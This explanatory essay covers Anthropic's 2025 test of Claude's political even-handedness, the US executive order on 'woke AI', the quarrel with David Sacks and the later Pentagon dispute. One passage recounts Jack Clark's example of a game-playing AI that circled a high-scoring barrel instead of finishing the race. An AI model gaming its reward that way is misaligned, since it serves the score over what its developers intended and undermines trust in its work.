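# Anthropic's Test of Claude's Political Even-Handedness and the "Woke AI" Accusations of 2025

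## The accusations against Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to answer users. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of promoting "woke AI", the Trump administration's label for AI systems that it regards as carrying left-wing ideology. Sacks also accused it of spreading fear to win regulation that favoured it. On 13 November Anthropic published a test of political bias in which Claude scored near the top of six models. The company's standard, which it calls even-handedness, is that opposing political views should get equal depth, engagement and quality of help.

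A model's political lean, the side its answers tend to favour, can have several sources. In its first training a model learns to predict text, so a view common in that text is likely to turn up in its answers. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers from people or other AI models. If the raters tend to prefer one side's way of talking about abortion or immigration, the model learns that preference. Developers also write a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, and a line there can tilt the answers or correct a tilt. Much of this is unintentional. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), conceded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs".

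### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

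DEI, which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, is the only ideology that the order names. Trump called it "an existential threat to reliable AI". He counted as DEI suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. He gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples show a left-wing slant, and the order gives no example of a right-wing one.

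The order is narrower than its title might suggest. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, so a company that sells only to businesses and the public can ignore it. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. Vendors can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, and the order discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the violation loses the contract and pays to decommission the model. The order mattered to Anthropic because the company was offering Claude across the federal government for $1.

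Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days, until 20 November, to turn the principles into guidance. The office issued it three weeks late, on 11 December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model, to amend existing contracts where practicable, and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the director extends it. Vought repeated the neutrality principle but dropped the words "such as DEI".

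Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document describing the model, system or data, guides for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. Bias test results are not required, but an agency may ask for them if it decides that its planned use calls for more information. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* therefore makes the demand sound firmer than it is. Vought's example of a suitable test method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which also describes the test Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. Merve Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

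### The quarrel of October 2025

The order named no AI company. The dispute over Anthropic began with a speech that Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley. He published the text on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. He wrote that present AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

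Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid". He was afraid partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. His example was a program that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It steered a boat in a racing game, and instead of finishing the race, it endlessly circled the same high-scoring barrel, setting the boat on fire each time. He was also afraid because AI systems had begun to contribute code to their own successors. He proposed mild remedies. Companies should listen to the public's worries, and the public should force them to publish data on employment, mental health and misaligned systems. Clark did not name any bill or discuss left and right. A suspicious reader could still find grounds for suspicion in his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious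 things".

On 14 October, Sacks replied on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear ..." (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

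The dispute soon turned to loyalty. After Dave Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) appeared, Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he pointed to the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had positioned itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". There was some basis for this claim, since Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and, according to Nolan, had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

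On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and said that some other labs were disregarding safety. He acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks replied that the praise came from "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". He also wrote that the real issue was that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic-run states such as California, a charge 404 Media quoted in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

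### Bias and regulatory capture

This exchange combines two complaints that require different evidence. The first is that Claude's answers favour the left, which anyone can check by giving Claude political requests and examining its responses. The second is that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation so that it serves an established company and burdens its rivals. The evidence for that lies in bills, lobbying records and compliance costs. Whether Claude leans left or is neutral does not show whether Anthropic lobbied for self-serving rules or wanted to hinder startups.

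The "backdoor" charge is mainly a prediction about what state laws will do to every developer's models, so it fits neither description neatly. Sacks had explained the reasoning, which is better than his posts suggest, on the *All-In* podcast in early October, before Clark's essay appeared. Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* contains a transcript.

Sacks said that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand in total, and that 118 AI laws had already passed. California's new law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report on safety risks. Sacks granted that on its own it would be "a bunch of red tape" and not so bad, but he said a startup might have to comply with 50 such laws, each with its own deadlines and its own authority to report to. He thought this might be worse than the European Union's system, which had at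 least tried to settle on one authority. He also called SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent", because its sponsor, the state senator Scott Wiener, and his allies had 17 more AI bills.

Sacks used Colorado to show where this was heading. In May 2024 the state passed a law banning "algorithmic discrimination", which includes disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group even where nobody used race or sex to decide. If a mortgage officer uses an AI model to assess applicants on credit ratings and financial holdings alone, and one racial group fares worse, the state could prosecute both the lender and the model's developer, even though the model's answer was truthful. Sacks thought developers could comply only by building "a new DEI layer" into their models. On this view, a state can make AI "woke" through liability law without regulating political speech. Sacks returned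 to the Colorado example in December, in an interview covered in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*.

Two decisions brought Anthropic into the argument. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed as "too blunt". The moratorium would have blocked laws like Colorado's. Then, on 8 September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the only major AI company to do so before the bill became law. The endorsement helps Sacks's case by saying the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", since a rule that makes others do what a company already does adds little burden for that company. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* also reports that Anthropic spent $910,000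 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple what it spent the quarter before.

The link between SB 53 and "woke AI" is nonetheless weak. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines by thresholds such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not regulate what a model may say about politics. Colorado's law might do so indirectly, but Sacks's October posts gave no evidence that Anthropic was involved in it. The only connection between Anthropic and the Colorado law is the company's opposition to the moratorium, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1. MeriTalk reported that Sacks himself attributed that defeat to Republicans' unwillingness to be seen helping "Big Tech".

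"Principally responsible" is also hard to defend because legislators in 50 states were producing hundreds of bills, and Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic was behind them. The more modest charge that Anthropic supported a state law that suited it still stands. Whether that counts as capture depends largely on whom the law burdens, a question Amodei took up in his reply. In June 2026, when Sacks was no longer the administration's AI czar, Fortune (2026) said he had made the capture accusation repeatedly.

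### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his statement on 21 October. He did not name Sacks, referring only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances". Most of the text is about policy. He listed the company's work for the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and noted that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan. He said that Anthropic hired both Republicans and Democrats. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance on maximising the good that AI does and minimising the bad, and said that this "perfectly captures our view".

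On the moratorium, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had objected to a single proposed amendment, which would have blocked states from regulating AI without offering a federal alternative. He preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws and said he had proposed one months earlier. Both he and Sacks ultimately wanted a federal rule, but they disagreed about whether states should be free to act before Congress does. Amodei held that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

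Amodei answered the charge of harming startups by pointing to an exemption in SB 53. He wrote that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that threshold. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is slightly narrower than he made it sound. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that all developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report with basic information such as release dates, intended uses and restrictions. But the law covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, more than 10^26 calculations, so it does not apply to startups that build on another company's model or train a small one of their own. Amodei therefore has the stronger argument about SB 53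 itself, since the heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and companies of its size. His answer is weaker against Sacks's worry about 50 different regimes, because other states need not copy California's threshold.

Amodei dealt with the bias charge in two short paragraphs at the end. He called the claim that Anthropic's models are "uniquely politically biased" unfounded and contradicted by the data, citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, another from Stanford, and Anthropic's own documentation for its latest models. He was denying that Claude was more biased than its competitors. He did not claim that it had no lean, and he granted that no model from any provider is "fully politically balanced in every reply". He added, correctly, that anyone can make any model look slanted by selecting certain answers, so a handful of quoted replies can't establish whether Claude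 is biased.

Anthropic published its own larger-scale measurement on 13 November, just over three weeks later. Fortune (2025) covered it the next day, alongside Sacks's accusations of liberal ideology and regulatory capture.

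## How Anthropic's test works and what it found

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, posted on 13 November 2025, describes how Claude should ideally handle political topics. Claude should not volunteer political opinions. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, stay accurate on every topic, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually be able to make one that people who hold the view would recognise and support. Anthropic calls this passing the "Ideological Turing Test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

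Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed because people find it harder to form their own judgments when a model argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

### The system prompt and character training

Anthropic uses two tools to bring Claude closer to this ideal. One is the system prompt for its website and apps. The version in Anthropic's *System Prompts* has a section on even-handedness, which tells Claude to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make. Claude should do this even for positions it "strongly disagrees with", and refuse only very extreme ones, such as those advocating targeted political violence. It may decline to share its own opinions on current political disputes, but need not deny having them. It must also end any persuasive piece with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes,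 even when it agrees with the position.

Anthropic must have added this section in the weeks before the November post, which mentions a recent update to the prompt. In mid or late October, Anthropic's page showed the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 without the section. The page now includes it under prompts dated August and September 2025, which makes the section look older than it is.

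The other tool is character training. Anthropic writes first-person descriptions of traits it wants Claude to have, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that come closer to them. In one, Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In another, it aims to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024 and calls the process experimental.

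In one trait, Claude says it does not produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as propaganda, yet some of the test's prompts ask for a persuasive essay. The system prompt eases this conflict by telling Claude to present such an essay as the case that others would make.

### From a pair of prompts to a score

Anthropic's method, called Paired Prompts, gives a model the same task on the same topic from two opposing political sides and compares the answers. The company had reported political bias results for each new model since February 2025, using a manual version of the method. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document on testing released with that model in September, gives an example. One prompt asks the model to argue that student loan forgiveness is good economic policy, and the other asks it to argue that the policy is bad.

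In September Anthropic checked each pair for similar length, tone and use of caveats, and for equal willingness to argue. A pair counted as substantially asymmetric if it failed at least three checks or failed any one badly. Sonnet 4.5 produced such pairs 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic warned that the samples were fairly small.

The November version is automated and much larger. Shen, Appel, Tucker and colleagues (2025) published its prompts and grading instructions in a repository called *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. They drew 150 topics, each with two opposing positions, from 60 broad categories in American politics, such as abortion and police reform. The test applies nine types of task to each topic, which makes 1,350 pairs of prompts, or 2,700 prompts for each model. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive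 essay, telling a funny story, evaluating evidence and saying whether the model would support a policy.

In this version, the model would answer the two student loan prompts separately, with no follow-up. A grader, an AI model that scores other models' answers against written criteria, would then compare the two answers. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. For arguments like these, the criteria are the quality of the evidence and the persuasiveness of the writing. For stories, they are originality, craft and how well the piece holds attention, and for explanations, they are comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy.

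The grader has three options: answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, so Shen and colleagues can measure the probability Sonnet 4.5 assigns to "similarly helpful". If it is more than 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed. Suppose the grader assigns 0.62 to "similarly helpful", 0.30 to the answer supporting loan forgiveness and 0.08 to the answer opposing it. The pair passes and counts the same as a pair at 0.99. If the probabilities were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the pair would fail, even though "similarly helpful" would still be the most likely option. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so it does not show which side got the better answer in the pairs that fail.

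For the other two measures, the grader rates each answer separately from 1 to 5. On opposing perspectives, a 1 is a clear, confidently presented argument, and a 5 is an answer hedged so heavily that its position is hard to make out. Shen and colleagues add the probabilities of a 4 and a 5, average the result over the two answers, and again apply the threshold of 0.5. The refusal rate is calculated the same way, on a scale from literal compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. An answer that does the task is not a refusal, even if the model apologises or adds a warning.

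A high figure for opposing perspectives is therefore not always good, since a user who asked for a persuasive essay may not want one that scores 5. Averaging the two answers' probabilities can also hide one-sided hedging. If one answer has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.15, the average is 0.55 and the pair counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives, even though the model has qualified only one side's case. In September, Anthropic compared the caveats in the two answers directly and found that unequal caveats were the most common imbalance in Sonnet 4.5. The November version compares caveats only to the extent that the grader considers them when judging which answer is more helpful.

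### The scores

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from other companies. The table also shows whether each model had a system prompt and roughly how many pairs it failed on even-handedness. Anthropic gives the opposing-perspectives and refusal figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only in charts, so the table takes those four numbers from Shapiro's *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. Shapiro wrote the article with help from ChatGPT, so those numbers are a little less certain than the rest.

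| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Failed pairs out of 1,350 | Opposing perspectives | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 97% | about 41 | 19% | 3% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | 96% | about 54 | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | about 68 | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | about 81 | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 89% | about 149 | 17% | 4% |
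| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Yes | 66% | about 459 | 31% | 9% |

Opus 4.1 gave one side noticeably better help in about one pair out of 20, and Llama 4 in about one out of three. These figures are approximate because Anthropic rounds scores to whole percentages, so a score of 95% could mean from 61 to 74 failed pairs.

Some press reports give different numbers for Claude. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) put both Claude models at 95% for even-handedness, and eWeek's *Anthropic* put Sonnet 4.5 at 28% for opposing perspectives. Anthropic had originally published the 28% figure, then corrected it to 35% on 24 November without explaining the error. The correction moved Sonnet 4.5 from fourth place to second on that measure, ahead of Grok 4 and Llama 4.

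### How precise the scores are

The top four models scored within three points of each other on even-handedness, and Anthropic treats them as about equal. A rough calculation supports this, but only if it accounts for the test's repeated topics.

If the 1,350 pairs were independent, the standard error of a score p would be √(p(1 − p)/1,350). For a score of 95%, that is about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 points. Gemini's three-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 would then be nearly four standard errors of the difference between the two scores, too large to attribute to chance.

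But the pairs are not independent, because each topic has nine of them. A model that makes a weak case for one side of the abortion debate in an essay will probably do so in a story too. If all nine results on a topic came out the same, the test would amount to only 150 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about ±3.5 points. The real figure is somewhere in between. If the correlation among the nine results were 0.25, for instance, it would be about ±2 points.

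Anthropic adds that every run of the test generates fresh answers, so results may fluctuate somewhat beyond its reported confidence intervals. This could happen if something shifts many answers in the same run, because the simple formula for the intervals assumes that each pair varies independently of the others.

The order of the top four is therefore uncertain. GPT-5 probably scores lower than the Claude models, and Llama 4 is so far behind that sampling error cannot explain the gap. Since all six models answered the same prompts, comparing their results pair by pair would settle the close cases better than comparing overall percentages.

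### Checking the grader

Sonnet 4.5 graded every model in the main analysis, including itself. As a check, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade answers to a subsample of 250 prompts for each model. Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Opus 4.1's 94% of the time and GPT-5's 92% of the time. In a similar evaluation with human graders, Anthropic found only 85% agreement.

Chance agreement inflates these percentages, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would both pass 81% of them and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. With chance agreement at 82%, observed agreement of 92% would give a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

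Shen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They describe both as moderate agreement, note the imbalance, and argue that the human figure is a better measure than kappa or the raw percentages. The comparison shows that the AI graders are consistent, but not that they are right, since graders that make the same mistakes also agree, and two Claude models seem especially likely to make the same ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also disagreed on 8% of verdicts, more than the 5% or 6% of pairs that the Claude models failed, which is another reason not to make much of a gap of one or two points.

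Anthropic also compared the overall scores that each grader gave the models. The correlations between Sonnet 4.5's and Opus 4.1's scores were above 0.99 for even-handedness, 0.89 for opposing perspectives and 0.91 for refusals. Between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's, they were 0.86, 0.76 and 0.82. Anthropic concluded that the results did not depend strongly on the grader, but each correlation is based on only six models. With so few, the usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.86 a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.98. One outlier such as Llama 4 can also raise a correlation a lot.

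Anthropic could not get GPT-5's probabilities, so it had GPT-5 name one of the options outright, and then looked for the probability threshold at which Sonnet 4.5's verdicts best matched GPT-5's. A threshold of 0.5 worked well enough for even-handedness and refusals. Anthropic had to lower it to 0.1 for opposing perspectives, which suggests that GPT-5 was counting many more answers as hedged than Sonnet 4.5 was. The percentages in the opposing perspectives column of the table depend heavily on the threshold.

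The graders differed most over Llama 4's even-handedness, so its 66% depends more on the choice of grader than any other model's score does. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports reviewing the disputed cases by hand. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the task, for example by saying that the issue was complex and people disagreed. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got real help but one argument was clearly deeper or had better evidence. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. Its stricter reading fits Anthropic's definition better, since the company asks for similar depth and strength of evidence.

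### Settings and caveats

Anthropic tested the models under different conditions. Both Claude models had the latest system prompt from Anthropic's website, which includes instructions on even-handedness. Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. Anthropic said it had included system prompts where they were publicly available.

This matters most for the opposing perspectives measure. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to end persuasive pieces with the other side's objections, which is close to what the measure counts. The four models with system prompts ranked above the two without. That may be a coincidence, but the test cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of its prompt. The even-handedness scores don't follow this pattern, since Gemini came first without a prompt and Llama 4 came last with one.

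The Claude scores also apply only to Claude on Anthropic's own website. Developers who build Claude into their own products do not get this system prompt, and Anthropic does not require them to follow its standards for political answers. The company found that system prompts "can appreciably influence model even-handedness", but the post has no score for Claude without one.

Anthropic also used different settings for extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It switched extended thinking off for Claude and on for Grok 4, and used low settings for GPT-5 and Gemini. Turning it on for the Claude models did not significantly improve their scores. In the September version, however, extended thinking had reduced Sonnet 4.5's substantial asymmetries from 5.3% to 1.3%, though on a small sample.

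Anthropic listed several limits of the test. It deals mainly with American politics, and every pair counts equally, so a minor dispute has the same weight as abortion. Each answer is a single reply to a short prompt, so the test doesn't measure whether Claude stays even-handed when a user argues back over a long conversation.

The choice of criteria was partly a matter of judgment. If the grader required two answers to match in every detail, almost no model would pass, and if it compared only their length, it would miss slanted wording. Anthropic said it had looked for a "happy medium". It acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that very different measures "might show quite different results". Anthropic released the test so that others could rerun or change it, and was still using it in 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

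## Was the publication sincere or a concession to pressure?

Anthropic published its test 30 days after Sacks attacked the company on X and a week before the deadline for federal guidance on "woke AI". The company presented it as the next step in earlier work and as an offer to the rest of the industry. The Decoder, an AI news site, saw the test as a concession to the Trump administration. Conservative critics have given Anthropic's claims of neutrality little weight because they think the company leans left.

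### What supporters and critics said

Anthropic's post doesn't mention the executive order. Axios quoted the company's statement that "a shared standard for measuring political bias will benefit the entire AI industry." Anthropic also said it hoped to create one with others in the field. It lists its goals in the prompt repository as transparency and "improving industry consensus". eWeek was impressed that a company had tested its own chatbot for political favouritism and then given competitors the data to check the result.

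The Decoder's short news item *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* made the clearest accusation of appeasement. It called the move toward such tests "likely tied" to the executive order and said Anthropic was bringing Claude into line with "current political demands in the US". Its evidence was one of the traits Anthropic uses in training, about the importance of traditional values and institutions. This evidence is weak because the same trait also mentions more progressive views.

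Few other people explicitly called the test appeasement. In a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied at frontpage, most critics complained that Claude would treat true and false claims alike. One commenter thought the policy suited a business that wanted to alienate "as few customers as possible". Another called the goal "kind of ridiculous" but conceded that Anthropic had to protect itself against American politics. These commenters accused Anthropic of commercial caution more than of giving in to Trump.

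404 Media was harsher, but it was criticizing Amodei's October statement, which came out three weeks before the test. It wrote that he "directly grovels to Trump" in response to his list of friendly dealings with the administration, including an energy summit where he and Trump had "a good conversation". 404 Media also thought he was trying to calm investors.

Conservative critics have focused on the people around Claude. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas (2026) contrasted Anthropic's promises with the left-leaning donors of three outside groups that advise the company. Two of those donors, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, had also bought Anthropic shares. Lucas reported that some of the groups had conservative or libertarian donors too, and an Anthropic spokesperson told him the company's partners "span the political spectrum".

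Sibarium (2026) objected in the Washington Free Beacon article *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that several senior Anthropic employees do not believe in objective moral truth, including a philosopher who helped write the "constitution" used to train Claude. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, warned that AI companies could tilt politics by denying their tools to lawful groups with "disfavored views". A test of Claude's answers does not measure donors, employees' philosophy or the choice of customers, so even a perfect score would not address these complaints.

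### What came before the pressure

The day after Anthropic's post, Fortune published *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025). Later that day, the magazine added a correction saying that an earlier version had "mischaracterized Anthropic's timeline and impetus for political bias training", which had begun in early 2024. Roytburg also pointed to a post on elections from February 2024, when Joe Biden was president, in which Anthropic mentioned testing its model for "misinformation and bias".

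In its correction, Fortune withdrew its account of why the training began, but that doesn't settle why Anthropic published a test in November 2025. In the corrected article, Roytburg still writes that the announcement came amid "unusually strong political pressure" and that the company "has now had to prove its political neutrality".

Some independent evidence supports the early date. In June 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that Claude 3 was the first model to go through character training (Willison (2024), in *Claude's Character*). The quotation confirms when the method began, but Anthropic's examples of traits were curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, so it doesn't confirm that the political traits were there from the start. Anthropic's published bias assessments are weaker evidence that it acted independently of political pressure, because they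 began in February 2025, five months before the order but a month after Trump returned to office.

Claude's behaviour also changed during 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter, a political scientist, asked several models more than 80 questions from two political quizzes and described the results in Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4 answered readily and often explained its choices at length, while Sonnet 4.5 regularly refused to take a position. The executive order came between the release of Sonnet 4 in May and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so it could have influenced the change, but Sacks's October posts came too late to do so.

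The best evidence for pressure is that Anthropic added the section on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt in the weeks after Sacks's attack. This changed how Claude behaves as well as how the company describes it. Still, the addition has an innocent explanation, because Anthropic's testing had found that system prompts can affect even-handedness.

OpenAI had also published an evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a month before Anthropic published its own, and Axios noted that technology companies were adjusting their policies to placate Republicans even before Trump signed the order. If politics influenced the timing, the federal purchasing rules and the general political mood probably mattered at least as much as the quarrel with Sacks.

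Anthropic may have had different reasons for building the test and for publicising it. Before November, the company published its bias results in system cards, which few people outside the field read. When Amodei cited two of those cards in October, he was asking readers to trust the company's own figures. A public test that anyone could rerun, with rivals' scores beside Claude's, was a much better defence. Most likely, Anthropic had wanted Claude to be even-handed for well over a year, and the accusations gave it a strong reason to say so prominently in November. Only the company's internal records could show how much the accusations mattered.

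### Whether the test fits the order

Anthropic's test measures only part of what the order asks for, whereas a test designed to satisfy the administration would presumably have followed the order more closely. The order's first principle is truth-seeking, but the test compares Claude's two answers with each other and considers accuracy only for some tasks. Even-handedness can also conflict with truth-seeking. A Hacker News commenter who had read the prompts said they include the position that Biden won the 2020 election illegitimately. A model does well on such a pair by helping equally with the false claim and its opposite.

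The order's second principle, ideological neutrality, is closer to Anthropic's standard. But it largely concerns partisan judgments that users did not ask for, while nearly all of the test's prompts ask for help with a political position. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether Claude would volunteer such judgments. Axios also observed that the order's definition of bias points to supporting the government's own position on issues such as DEI. In Anthropic's test, unequal help counts against Claude whichever side benefits.

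Vought's December guidance, which gives testing pairs of prompts as an example, is a closer match. Anthropic published first, so it cannot have been following the final text, but it may have hoped to influence the guidance. A company that expects the government to start asking for bias tests has good reason to put its own method forward first. That would be a fairly ordinary political motive, and Anthropic could have had it while also believing that its method was good.

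### Relations with the administration after November 2025

If the test had been part of a wider attempt at appeasement, Anthropic would probably have softened its policy positions too. Its tone did become friendlier for a while. On 4 December 2025, Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, described the visit as an effort to repair strained relations. A spokesperson stressed that the company agreed with Trump about winning the AI race. But Amodei kept arguing for strict export controls on chips, even though the government had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

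The friendlier tone did not last. In mid-January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in a speech at SpaceX that "Department of War AI will not be woke", using the administration's name for the Defense Department. The dispute that followed was over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to concede (Hendrix, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026).

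Anthropic kept both limits. The department then named it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for foreign firms such as Huawei, Wirtschafter wrote in Nextgov. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Wirtschafter found this ironic because Claude had been among the models that best avoided taking political sides in her tests.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). But Emil Michael, an undersecretary, said afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation under another law, which may partly explain his statement.

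This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic would do whatever was necessary to keep the government's business. Claude was the only leading model on the department's classified systems, so the company had a lot to lose. It is weaker evidence about whether the November test was sincere, because publishing a bias test requires little of a company, which might readily do so under pressure and still refuse a demand that required much more.

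Anthropic's later use of the test is more relevant. In April 2026, two months after Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that the company still ran its political evaluations before every model launch. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%. By then the test seemed unlikely to help win over the administration, though the midterm elections gave Anthropic another reason to show that Claude was fair. The hoped-for shared standard had not appeared by March, when Wirtschafter wrote that the industry still had no common measure of political bias.

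Anthropic's policy positions hardly changed. According to Wirtschafter, it gave money to political action committees that were fighting federal efforts to override state AI laws. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, which forced the company to switch it off for all users for two weeks. Fortune observed that month that Amodei had not done what technology executives usually do to seek Trump's favour.

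Conservatives who disliked the company's lobbying were not sympathetic. Jon Decker, head of the advocacy group American Commitment, argued in a July opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), that Anthropic's "political advocacy and advertising" had invited the government to intervene and that the company was now suffering the consequences. He still called its strategy a "regulatory capture scheme".

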